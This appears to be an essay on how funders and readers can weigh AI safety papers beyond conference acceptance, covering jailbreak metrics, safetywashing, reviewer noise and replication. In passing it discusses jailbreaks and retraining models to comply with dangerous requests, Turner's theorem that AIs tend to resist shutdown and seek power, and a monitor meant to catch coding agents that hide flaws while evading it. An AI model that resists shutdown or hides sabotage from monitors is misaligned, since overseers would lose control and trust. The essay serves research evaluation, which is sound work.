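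Attacks on language models are usually measured by the share that succeed. Researchers often leave it to a second language model, called a judge, to decide what counts as success. Rando and colleagues point out that many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when the answer is harmless. Instructions for a bomb that would never work then count the same as instructions for one that would. People without specialist knowledge also struggle to tell the two apart. The fall from 40% to 5% in the refusal paper might therefore come largely from preventing answers that would not have helped anyone.

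A judge can also make a defence look too good. Suppose the refusal team had added a filter that blocked harmful answers and worked much like the judge. Both would miss the same harmful answers, so the measured attack success rate could drop to almost zero while those answers still reached the attacker. A model that refuses every request would also score perfectly, so the paper needs to show that ordinary users still get useful answers.

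How much protection a 5% success rate gives depends on how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, he would have a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰). Before the training, when the rate was 40%, five attempts would have given him a 92% chance. The defence slows him down, which may be enough to put off a casual user. Rando and colleagues make a similar distinction about the field as a whole, arguing that newer models may resist the average attack better but that resistance to the best attack has barely improved.

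### Safer, or just more capable?

Developers can raise scores on some safety tests simply by training a larger model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigate which tests this applies to. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting work as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves a model's other abilities.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score is a weighted sum of the test results, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (the "first principal component"), and it captured about 71%. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, with a higher safety score always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A negative correlation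 means that more capable models tend to score as less safe.

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety test that correlates with them about as strongly is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low.

| Safety test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
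| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used to study how people can supervise a superior AI | 78% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Understanding deliberately altered text | 46% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −31% |
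| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests examined were closely correlated with general capability. Arguments about what a test ought to measure were a poor way to predict which tests these would be. AdvGLUE (an earlier version of AdvGLUE++) and the jailbreak tests are both presented as measures of resistance to attack, yet AdvGLUE had a 66% correlation with general capability and the jailbreak tests had negative correlations.

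With 26 models, only the clear cases are reliable. Given sampling error alone, the figure for AdvGLUE++ could be anywhere from about 10% to 70%, while the figure for MT-Bench is very likely above 55%. Models from the same developer also resemble each other, so there are fewer than 26 independent observations. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and how closely a test tracks capability may have changed since then.

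One of their examples shows how a respectable measure can mislead. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Researchers often assess this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question it splits into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement

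Refinement is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers at a given level of confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95%. Both have a calibration error of zero, but the first has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. Anyone comparing the two scores would conclude that the second model reports its uncertainty far more faithfully, when it only answers more questions correctly. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

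The Brier score works much better when researchers compare one model before and after a change, because the model's accuracy then stays roughly the same. Many safety papers make this kind of comparison, and a high correlation in the table doesn't undermine them if they also show that capability did not rise. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers stay this careful once a test becomes popular. They cite BBQ, a test of social bias with two halves. Its creators included one half as a plain question-answering control, and it has a 77% correlation with capability. Google DeepMind still reported results on that half as a safety measure.

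Work on "alignment" tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its defenders argue, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, that a model in an unfamiliar situation might keep its abilities but lose the goals it seemed to have learned, so the work is necessary even if today's scores rise with capability. Ren and colleagues answer that, if so, current tests miss the failures that matter. This is a fair criticism of the tests. But they also conclude that alignment theory is "counterproductive" as a guide to research, which goes further than their correlations can support, because a test that misses a failure is no evidence that the failure won't happen.

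The correlation also doesn't show whether a test is any good. A test that measured nothing would have a correlation near zero. A property that improves with capability may still matter a great deal, since a medical assistant does less harm when it knows more medicine. The correlation helps a funder judge only whether the property would have improved anyway.

Ren and colleagues say that funders contribute to the problem, because researchers applying for safety grants have a reason to describe ordinary capability work as safety work. They say companies have a similar reason when the public or regulators are watching. They also describe "safety by association", in which people assume a paper concerns safety because a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it.

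The refusal paper does well here because general capability is unlikely to explain the fall from 40% to 5%. More capable models in the study were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, and the refusal team compared the same model before and after training. The paper's weakness is still its threat model.

### Will it hold for stronger models?

A safety paper usually reports on models that developers will soon replace, and some of the problems it tackles will go away as AI improves. ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, was built by collecting examples that fooled the best language models of the time. Ren and colleagues found that scores on it now have an 81.5% correlation with general capability, so it no longer measures a separate weakness. They advise researchers to leave such problems to the ordinary progress of AI and to work on those that persist or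 get worse.

Sycophancy and dangerous knowledge both got worse with capability in their data. The refusal paper's defence, if it worked, would be more useful on a stronger model, which could provide more help to someone building a weapon. But a stronger model can also decipher disguised requests that a weaker one cannot, such as those written in an unusual code, and the training examples would not have covered those. The team could test several sizes of the same model and report whether the success rate rises or falls with size, which a single result on a small model cannot show.

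Rando and colleagues note that companies often update commercial models without announcing it, so researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment on the version they tested. ICML takes thirteen weeks to reach a decision, and by then the model a paper describes may no longer be available.

### What reviewers' scores predicted

If reviewers could recognise research that would turn out to matter, their scores should help predict a paper's later influence. The follow-up to NeurIPS 2014 is the best test available for a single conference, although it covers machine learning in general and measures influence by citations. In it, Cortes and Lawrence found almost no link between the quality scores reviewers gave accepted papers and the papers' citations.

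Besides scoring quality, reviewers rated whether a paper might have a major impact or was unlikely to have much. The form told them to judge impact independently of quality, so a technically strong paper could still get a low mark for impact. Reviewers also stated how confident they were in their reviews.

| What reviewers scored in 2014 | Correlation between two committees | Correlation with later citations, accepted papers |
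|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Potential impact | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Confidence in their own review | 0.39 | 0.25 |

The figures in the last column have a standard error of about 0.05, so reviewers' guesses about impact predicted citations, but only slightly. Two committees agreed much less about impact than about quality, partly because the form offered only two answers, which loses information. The best predictor of citations was the reviewers' confidence, which was not meant to describe the paper. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident when a paper is clearly written, and that clear papers also attract more citations.

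The near-zero figure for quality is less damning than it looks, because NeurIPS had already used quality scores to choose the accepted papers. That removed most of the variation the scores could have explained, a problem statisticians call restricted range. Similarly, height helps a lot in basketball, but it does not predict very well who scores most among professional players, because nearly all of them are tall. Srinivasan and Morgenstern (2021), in *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review*, consider restricted range the likely reason for the low correlation.

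Restricted range can explain much of the gap in correlation between accepted and rejected papers, though perhaps not all of it. Suppose scores and the logarithm of citations follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.30 across all submissions, and the conference accepts the top quarter by score. The accepted papers then have about half the original spread in scores, and their correlation drops to 0.15. The rejected papers have nearly three-quarters of the spread and a correlation of 0.22, which is what Cortes and Lawrence found for the rejected papers they could trace. For accepted papers, however, they found a correlation of 0.05, about two standard errors below 0.15.

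Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at telling good ones apart. Another possible reason for the difference is that a rejected paper with high scores had a better chance of getting into another well-known conference, where more people would read and cite it. Accepted papers all had the same advantage because they all appeared at NeurIPS.

Citations would be a poor measure of importance for safety even if reviewers could predict them perfectly. Researchers cite papers that are useful for their own, so a paper's citation count depends on how many people work on its topic. They also cite papers to disagree with them. Gilmer and colleagues, for example, cited more than fifty defence papers to argue that the threat those papers addressed was unrealistic. Cortes and Lawrence note that citations don't measure a paper's adoption by industry, use in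 public policy or effect on public awareness, and a safety paper may well do most of its good in those ways. A paper that led one AI company to fix a dangerous flaw could prevent more harm than a benchmark with a thousand citations.

### What outside reviewers are good for

Some safety researchers defend conference review on more modest grounds. In online discussions, one called it a basic check that work is "real", meaning new, clearly communicated and above some minimum standard. Another argued that many safety forum posts would quickly fail review, either because someone else had already done the work or because the author had not thought it through. People who share a forum also share jargon and assumptions, and may not notice when an argument depends on them, so outside reviewers have an advantage. An author who expects a sceptical stranger to read the paper has to look up the earlier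 literature and explain each step.

The 2021 experiment gives this argument some support. In several of the disputed cases, one committee found very similar earlier work that the other missed, so reviewers catch reinvention, though not reliably. A policymaker who knows nothing about a paper should find it reassuring that several people outside the authors' circle understood it and thought it was new.

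The researchers who disagree mostly object that conference publication takes too much time away from research. One full-time alignment researcher wrote that, for some projects, getting results into a conference would cut the amount of research done by half or more, and might change which questions people chose to study. He argued that a preprint or a clear blog post can reach machine-learning researchers and takes much less time. Others answered that he was unusually good at seeking out critics on his own, and that most people would get less feedback without formal review.

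The founders of the journal *Alignment* wrote in their announcement that machine-learning conferences place too much weight on short-term capabilities and too little on long-term conceptual understanding, and that their reviewers are rushed and weakly motivated. If they are right, a rejection is weaker evidence about the quality of a theoretical safety paper than of an experimental one, because the committee may have wanted a better benchmark score. However, the founders gave no figures, and they were encouraging researchers to submit to their new journal. They are also wary of relying heavily on their own judgment of a paper's long-term effect on the world. Acceptance by alignment specialists would therefore be better evidence that a paper deepens understanding of the subject, but it would not show how much harm the paper prevents.

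### A theorem its author came to doubt

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alex Turner and colleagues, is a well-documented case that bears on both arguments. It formalizes an old worry that an AI system with almost any goal would resist being switched off and try to gain power, because staying on and having power help with most goals.

The core of the argument is a counting exercise about an agent that can end up in one of four states. In the first it is switched off, and it can reach the other three only by staying on. If each state has a different reward, the "off" state has the highest in a quarter of the possible orderings. In the other three-quarters, an agent that wants the highest reward must stay on. Turner and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of environments, the best strategy for most reward functions keeps options open in this way. They were careful about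 the limits of the result, and an appendix contains a counterexample in which the action that gives an agent more power is not the one that is more often best.

NeurIPS accepted the paper as a spotlight in 2021. This counts against the claim that conferences care only about capabilities, since the paper contains a theorem about danger and does not improve any model's performance. That September, Turner told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the paper was part of his reason for doubting that a safe AI should maximise an objective.

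By May 2023 he had changed his mind about its relevance. He added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the forum post in which he had presented the result, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected to how it treated rewards. The theorem is about an agent that has found the best possible strategy for collecting reward. In practice, developers use rewards during training to make the actions that led to them more likely. The trained model may have learned many different habits and goals, and need not pursue reward or come close to the best strategy. Counting reward functions therefore does not show how many trained models would seek power.

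Others have questioned the theorem's relevance too. Before NeurIPS accepted the paper, an online commenter warned against using it for outreach even if a leading conference accepted it, and against citing it as formal proof of a core argument about AI risk. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, later examined how much this and similar theorems bear on the chance that AI will soon threaten humanity's survival.

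The committee did not make an obvious mistake, because the theorem was new and correct, and defenders of peer review say that reviewers can check those things. Nobody asked the reviewers to predict whether trained models would resemble optimal agents, and at the time Turner did not seem to think the possibility that they wouldn't was a fatal objection either. His later verdict is also open to dispute. He has said that he remains proud of the paper, and other safety researchers have used its methods to study when a trained agent would avoid being shut down. A reader who thinks that future AI systems will behave almost optimally could reasonably find the theorem more relevant than Turner does.

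The sequel suggests that the level of acceptance is no guide to relevance. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, drops the assumption that agents are optimal. Its result applies to many kinds of decision-maker, so long as changing a setting such as the reward function can redirect what they pursue. Turner considers this paper more applicable to real AI systems than the first one, but NeurIPS accepted it in 2022 as a poster, not a spotlight.

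### Influence without an acceptance

In the same 2023 note, Turner told people who planned to read only one of his alignment posts to choose *Reward is not the optimization target*, a forum essay that explains his objection to treating trained models as reward seekers. Anyone who judged his work by conference acceptances would have picked the paper he came to doubt and missed the essay that explains his doubts.

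Similarly, Rando and colleagues cite Gilmer and colleagues' critique of adversarial-example research when they discuss the limits of studying tiny changes to images, and they still cite it as a preprint, eight years after it appeared. A funder in 2018 who counted only conference papers would have seen dozens of accepted or submitted defences and missed the argument that most of them addressed the wrong threat. Neither example proves that a committee would have rejected the work. The clearest safety example of a rejection that other experts reversed is still the paper by Qi and colleagues, which NeurIPS rejected in 2024 and ICLR honoured a year later.

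Like the famous rejections, these cases show what can happen but not how often. To find that out, someone would have to take a random sample of accepted and rejected safety papers, wait a few years, and have experts who do not know the decisions judge which papers had helped.

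## Other evidence a reader can gather and what it costs

Nobody has run that study, so a reader who needs to know more than the conference's decision has to gather evidence about the particular paper. The table lists such evidence roughly in order of how long it takes to gather, starting with evidence that takes almost no time. The times are estimates for a reader with some technical training.

| Evidence | Typical cost | What it mainly helps to judge |
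|---|---|---|
| Public reviews and meta-review | 20 minutes | Correctness, and the reasons for the decision |
| Forum comments | 10 minutes | Importance |
| Automated error checker | $30–$50, plus time to check what it flags | Correctness |
| Authors' ranking of their own papers | An email to each author | Which paper to read first |
| An expert's reading | An hour or more of the expert's time | Correctness and importance |
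| Paid specialist review | About $600–$1,500 per review, and several weeks | Correctness and importance |
| Independent replication | Often thousands of dollars | Correctness |

### Public reviews and forum comments

Suppose ICML accepts the refusal paper as a poster. Two reviewers score it just above the middle of the six-point scale and two just below. Those scores could come from very different reviews. Perhaps all four reviewers rate the paper's soundness highly, but two find it dull because similar training methods already exist. Or perhaps they like the idea, but the only reviewer with a confidence of 5 points out that the team generated its test disguises with the same program as its training disguises. In that case, the area chair recommends acceptance in the meta-review because the authors have promised a new test in the final version.

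The decision is the same with either set of reviews. The "dull" reviews should make a reader more confident that the fall from 40% to 5% is real, but no more confident that it matters. A reader of the other set knows to spend five minutes checking whether the final version contains the promised test. Without that test, the 5% may not hold for disguises that the program did not produce.

Some public reviews contain little that is specific to the paper. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) analysed the 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, 21% of which detection software had labelled as fully machine-generated. They also had AI agents review 60 of the papers. The agent built on Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of those 60 papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared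 for fewer than 1% of papers. A remark that names an equation, a table or a missing experiment therefore deserves more weight than a question that would suit any paper.

Scores from machine-generated reviews also match the committee's decisions less closely than human reviewers' scores do. Among papers with both kinds of review, a randomly chosen accepted paper scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time on human scores and 71% on machine scores. This doesn't show that the human scores were more accurate.

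Comments on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are better for learning how important specialists think a paper is. In an online debate about whether the Alignment Forum should have formal reviews, one researcher expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing, though he thought comments on the details would be more useful. He doubted that reviewers would catch many errors, since they would need to reason better than the authors. Someone replied that reviewers would only need to make different mistakes. He accepted the point but still did not expect formal review to work.

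The same researcher said he gave authors feedback mostly in private, because writing it for strangers would take perhaps ten times as much work. A lack of public criticism is therefore weak evidence that specialists have found nothing wrong. They may have raised problems with the authors privately, or may never have read the paper closely, since only a few popular posts are read that carefully.

### Automated checkers

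Refine.ink, a commercial service that the founders of the journal *Alignment* recommend, charges $30 to $50 to examine a paper and takes about half an hour. A reader should use such a tool to find possible errors and ignore any overall score it gives, because rewriting alone can raise AI reviewers' scores. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers in response to a machine-generated review, without adding any new science, the scores rose by an average of 0.45 points.

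The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.15 with human scores and 0.49 with each other. The first figure is not much lower than the correlation between two human reviews of the same ICLR 2026 paper, which Arbuzov and colleagues estimated at 0.20 before discussion. The AI reviewers may agree more with each other only because they share blind spots.

Machines seem more useful for finding specific faults. Baumann and colleagues cite a survey at AAAI 2026, which supplied machine-written reviews alongside human ones. Participants preferred the machine-written reviews on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors, but thought they were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to make technical errors themselves. Someone still has to check each reported error against the paper, because about one in six reports from the GPT-5 checker that Bianchi and colleagues built was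 a false alarm.

A clean report is less reassuring the more mistakes the checker misses. Suppose that 30% of papers contain a substantive mistake, and that the checker wrongly reports one in 10% of the others. If it detects 60% of the flawed papers, a clean report lowers the chance of a mistake from 30% to 16%. If it detects only 21%, the chance is still 27%. Those detection rates match the two estimates of how many individual mistakes checkers find, so it is safer to treat a clean report as weak evidence.

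### Asking the authors

Authors know things about their papers that reviewers cannot see, such as which experiment worked only on the fifth attempt, but they also have good reason to praise all their work. The ICML 2023 organisers tried to get around this by asking authors with several submissions to rank them, because an author cannot rank every paper first.

The researchers who ran the experiment used the rankings to correct the reviewers' scores. Their method, the Isotonic Mechanism, changes the scores just enough that they no longer contradict the author's ranking. If an author ranks paper A above paper B, but reviewers gave A an average of 5 and B an average of 6, both papers get 5.5. If the reviewers already scored A higher, the scores stay the same.

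Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rejoinder*, their response to commentators, that the correction made scores more accurate for rankings of every length. For authors who ranked two papers, the mean squared error fell 15%, from 2.55 to 2.17. For those who ranked 17, it fell from 2.16 to 1.00, but there were only two such authors. Accuracy here means closeness to reviewers' shared judgment of a paper's quality, not to its correctness or importance.

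Only 24.3% of authors had more than one submission, but 77.0% of papers had at least one such author, so a conference could apply the method to most papers. The rankings had no consequences in 2023, but ICML 2026 has begun using the corrected scores in its decisions, which gives authors a reason to rank strategically. They might favour a graduating student's paper, or rank a borderline paper above one that is sure to be accepted.

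Su and colleagues also mention a follow-up study in which authors' rankings of their own papers strongly predicted citation counts. Part of the reason may be that authors are likely to promote and cite the papers they like best.

A survey at NeurIPS 2021 suggests how far to trust one author's opinion. When co-authors separately ranked papers they had written together, they disagreed about a third of the time. Suppose that one of two papers really is better, and that each co-author independently picks it with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

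agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If co-authors agree two-thirds of the time, q is about 0.79. An author's preference for one paper would then have a likelihood ratio of 3.7 (0.79/0.21), similar to the 3.3 that an acceptance has for a second committee's decision. The 3.7 is probably too high, because co-authors share hopes and blind spots that make them agree more often, which inflates the estimate of q.

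A funder can ask each author which of their papers does the most to reduce harm, and why. Turner gave this kind of answer unprompted when he told readers to choose his forum essay over his other alignment posts. The funder can trust the answer more when the grant does not depend on it.

### Asking an expert

Even specialists often disagree about which safety research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton measured this in *TASTE* (August 2026), a test of whether AI models can judge research proposals. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for safety experiments. They then recruited ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them. Four researchers scored each proposal on their own, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

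Before the discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal out of a pair 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, researchers agreed with members of the other pair 49% of the time, so talking had not brought them closer to people outside the conversation. Discussion at NeurIPS 2021 likewise barely brought the two committees closer together. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only for preferences that a researcher still held with "strong" confidence after the discussion.

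For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence in both scores. They estimate that other experts would agree with that researcher's choice 77% of the time in these clearest cases, but the figure doesn't measure agreement on safety proposals in general.

The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and the others, including later models such as Claude Opus 5, ranged from about 41% upwards, which chance could explain.

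The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which had no discussion partner. In the comments on the forum version of *TASTE*, one of its creators conceded it would be more accurate to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

More time would have resolved some of the disagreements. In 17% of them a researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% a researcher did not know about relevant earlier work. But careful reading does not settle the 23% that came from different expectations, for instance about how future AI systems will behave, or the 21% that came from differences in how researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success.

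The test also has only the researchers' opinions as correct answers, because nobody knows which proposals would have made AI safer. A model with a perfect score would have learned what these researchers prefer. Human judges of safety research have the same problem, and a funder who consults one expert gets a forecast that another might well dispute.

Unlike finished papers, proposals contain no results, so the researchers had no proofs or data to check. Experts would probably agree more often about whether a finished paper is correct. Much of the disagreement about importance would remain, since a paper's experiments cannot show how future systems will behave.

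AI models do much better when the result of a research decision can be measured. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert on each task, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. But Sherburn chose the problems, so a funder might reasonably ask a model which experiment would test the refusal paper's claim, and be more wary of its opinion on whether the claim is worth testing.

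A human expert's answer is more useful if the funder asks for reasons and a level of confidence. "I think this is promising" may be little better than a coin toss, but the funder can check a specific reason, such as the claim that anyone could retrain the refusal paper's model.

### Paying for specialist review

*Alignment*, a journal for AI alignment research, plans to pay reviewers and to publish a "reviewer abstract" with each accepted paper. In this summary of one to three paragraphs, a reviewer describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and says who would benefit from reading it.

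The founders expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review. Under their draft schedule, a reviewer who delivered a standard review of a 20-page paper a week early would earn $600. An excellent review delivered two weeks early would earn $1,500, including $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. They thought an average of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable because a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

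They had already tried the idea on a smaller scale at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. It offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for a reviewer abstract, which came to about $850 per paper. The organisers had worried that authors and reviewers would argue over the abstracts, but there was very little conflict. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to reply to authors after the conference.

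The ODYSSEY abstracts include reviewers' judgments that an acceptance alone does not convey. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson wrote a paper on when randomly initialised neural networks behave like random functions. Its anonymous reviewer called the main result a fairly straightforward but useful extension of earlier work. Aryeh Brill wrote a paper on how general abilities emerge as models grow. Its reviewer warned that it did not explain why these abilities appear so suddenly, and that its practical implications were unclear.

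Reviewer abstracts also have limits. ODYSSEY reviewers were asked to describe specific faults but avoid an overall verdict, so readers must judge how much those faults matter. *Alignment* also plans to let authors withdraw a paper if they cannot accept the reviewer's abstract, so the harshest abstracts may never appear.

The journal is too new to have a track record. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions. At about that time, its website listed four papers under review, and the editors had found three of the nine reviewers they needed for them. The site still promises to pay reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, and now calls the reviewer abstract a "review summary". A funder who can't wait could hire a specialist directly at similar rates and also ask how important the work is.

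### Replicating the result

An independent replication is the most direct evidence that an experimental result is correct. The median cost of a full replication is about $8,900 for the papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026, so it makes sense mainly before a large grant or a policy that depends on the result. A replication may also fail for reasons that don't count against the result, such as missing files, so the funder should budget time to ask the authors about a failure.

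A partial test can be much cheaper. If the refusal team has released its trained model, a contractor could write 50 new disguised requests and read the answers in about a day. If the true success rate of such requests is 5%, the chance that six or more get through is only 4%, and if the rate is 20%, the chance that five or fewer get through is only 5%. Fifty requests are enough to tell a strong defence from a mediocre one, at least for the kinds of disguise the contractor thinks of.

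The contractor could also spend a few hours retraining the model to comply with dangerous requests. This would test the introduction's claim about determined attackers, though it would not replicate anything in the paper.

### Two papers and two hours

A funder might have two hours to compare the work of two teams and be able to support only one. One team wrote the refusal paper, which ICML has accepted. The other has posted a preprint that nobody has formally reviewed. The preprint describes a monitor, a second AI model that watches a coding agent and raises an alarm when the agent hides a flaw in the software it writes. In the team's tests, the monitor caught 90% of the flaws.

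If 60% of papers like these are correct, and an acceptance has a likelihood ratio between 1 and 2 for correctness, then the refusal paper has a 60% to 75% chance of being correct, compared with 60% for the preprint. That difference is too small to decide the grant, and it concerns only correctness.

The funder should spend five minutes submitting the preprint to an error checker, then use the half-hour wait to compare each paper's threat model with its experiments. She finds that the refusal paper claims to stop determined attackers but never tests one who retrains the model. The monitor paper assumes an agent that knows about the monitor and tries to avoid it, and tests that case. If she cares mainly about determined attackers, she can set the refusal paper aside without reading its reviews, because a more precise 5% figure would not change her choice.

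She has about 85 minutes left for the preprint. She spends 40 of them on the 90% figure, checking any errors flagged near it, how many attempts it covers, and how often the monitor raises a false alarm. She spends the rest calling someone who has built such monitors to ask whether a more capable agent would hide flaws in ways the team did not try.

If both papers had passed the first check, she would have read the refusal paper's public reviews next, since three or four reviewers had already looked for its faults. She would still have spent most of her time on the preprint, which nobody outside the team had formally checked.

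## Whether employers, funders and policymakers give acceptance too much weight

The funder who compared the refusal paper with the monitor paper had two hours to examine the work itself rather than rely on a conference's decision. Someone sorting 300 job applications has a few minutes for each, and "ICML 2026" is easy to spot on a CV. Relying on that line is sensible if it shifts the reader's judgement about as much as the evidence supports, but a larger shift gives acceptance too much weight.

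### How a study could detect overweighting

A group gives acceptance too much weight if learning that a paper was accepted changes its members' decisions and shifts their beliefs by more than the likelihood ratio warrants, even though they had the resources to get better evidence. A change in decisions proves little on its own, because a funder who cannot choose between two proposals may reasonably let an acceptance break the tie every time, even if it barely changes her opinion of either.

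An experimenter could measure the beliefs directly by giving grant reviewers papers that ICML had accepted, telling a randomly chosen half about the acceptance, and asking everyone how likely each main result is to be correct. Suppose the average answer is 60% among reviewers who weren't told and 90% among those who were. The odds rise from 1.5 to 9, so the reviewers treated acceptance as if it had a likelihood ratio of 6. The best available guess for the ratio for correctness is between 1 and 2, so they would clearly be giving acceptance too much weight. If the reviewers who were told had averaged 70% instead, the implied ratio would be about 1.6, which is within the plausible range.

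Whether an employer has time to look for better evidence than the venue depends on the stage of the decision. Reading the public reviews of one paper takes about 20 minutes, which, at one paper each, adds up to 100 hours for 300 applicants but less than two hours for five finalists. An employer drawing up a long list may therefore have no better option than to glance at venues, but one choosing between finalists has time to read the reviews.

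Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on machine-learning papers, let alone on safety papers. The available evidence is written criteria, records of what people cite, and the opinions of people who have sat on committees.

### Hiring and admissions

Raffel (2026) gives the most detailed inside account in the blog post *Throwback Thursday*. He wrote it in 2021 as the head of a new university lab and published it five years later because he still mostly agreed with it. When he first served on a graduate admissions committee at the University of North Carolina, many applicants had already published several papers at leading conferences. He found it tempting to choose them, and he thinks applicants have learned that they need publications before they apply. When he was a research scientist at Google Brain, managers sent emails after each round of decisions to celebrate the number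 of accepted papers. He adds that the standard ranking of computer science departments is based only on the number of accepted papers.

These observations show that people in machine learning pay attention to acceptances, but not how much an acceptance improves an applicant's chances, because Raffel does not compare successful applicants with unsuccessful ones. He also says that committees hiring faculty weigh recommendation letters, citations and the quality of the papers. No published study appears to measure the effect of acceptances on hiring by AI safety teams. Job advertisements could not show this effect either, because an employer that asks for "publications or equivalent experience" may still sort applications by venue.

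ICLR's organisers partly defend the practice. Explaining their 2027 submission rules, they wrote that the true impact of research often becomes visible only years later, and that publication meanwhile gives institutions a signal of quality when they allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power. The organisers have an interest in saying so, but universities often have to fill posts before the impact of candidates' research is clear.

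The employer's goals may also justify some of the weight given to acceptance. Raffel explains that supervisors like applicants with acceptances because such students may start publishing soon after they arrive. Past acceptances are fairly direct evidence of that, but much less direct evidence of whether an applicant chooses problems that matter and gets the right answer, which is what a safety team needs to know.

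Raffel mainly complains about incentives. He sorts papers into clearly bad ones that any competent committee would reject, clearly outstanding ones that any would accept, and a "messy middle" where the decision is close to a coin toss. Suppose a researcher can write either one outstanding paper a year or four from the middle, each with a 50% chance per submission. The outstanding paper brings one acceptance, while the four bring an average of two at the first attempt, or 3.5 if the researcher submits each up to three times, so anyone who counts acceptances will prefer the second strategy.

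According to Raffel, submitting repeatedly adds to the already large number of submissions, so overworked reviewers read less carefully and decisions become more random. That randomness makes submitting again even more worthwhile. He concludes that careers increasingly depend on a noisy signal and that the only meaningful way to judge researchers is to read their papers.

Raffel's three groups fit the NeurIPS experiments well. The downward spiral is less certain, since only the first-round scores at ICLR have clearly become less informative, and he names the field's popularity as another major cause of the growth in submissions. He also generalizes quickly from single papers to whole careers. An employer reading a CV usually sees the results of more than one decision, so some of the luck averages out.

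### What a count of acceptances can show

The more papers a researcher submits, the more luck averages out. Suppose that equally able researchers submit four papers each, and that every paper has a 30% chance of acceptance. By luck alone, 24% of them will have no acceptances (0.7⁴), 41% will have one, and 35% will have two or more. A hiring committee that judged them by acceptances would see wide differences in talent among equally able researchers.

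Researchers do differ, so suppose instead that half of the applicants are stronger and have a 40% chance of getting each paper accepted, while the other half have a 20% chance. If an employer interviews only people with a minimum number of acceptances, the results are as follows.

| Minimum acceptances from four submissions | Stronger applicants who qualify | Weaker applicants who qualify |
|---|---|---|
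| One | 87% | 59% |
| Two | 52% | 18% |
| Three | 18% | 3% |

Requiring two acceptances removes most of the weaker applicants but also nearly half of the stronger ones. That may suit an employer with hundreds of applicants for one post, but it is a poor rule for a small field that cannot find enough good people.

Longer records are more informative. If a stronger and a weaker researcher have each submitted four papers, the stronger one has more acceptances 60% of the time, the weaker one has more 15% of the time, and they tie the other 25%. After 20 submissions each, the stronger one has more about 89% of the time. Raffel's criticism therefore applies mainly to students and other beginners, whose careers are also the easiest to derail.

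A more serious defect of CVs is that they list acceptances but leave out rejections, so six acceptances from eight submissions look the same as six from twenty-four. With the 40% and 20% chances above, each acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the applicant being in the stronger group, and each rejection has a ratio of 0.75. The combined likelihood ratio is 36 for six acceptances and two rejections, which is strong evidence that the applicant is in the stronger group, but 0.36 for six acceptances and eighteen rejections, which favours the weaker group by nearly three to one.

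ICLR reports that fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers to its 2026 conference, and that many of them had acceptance rates well below the average. An employer who saw only their accepted papers might still be impressed. ICLR now limits each author to 20 submissions, though its organisers say they find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to that many.

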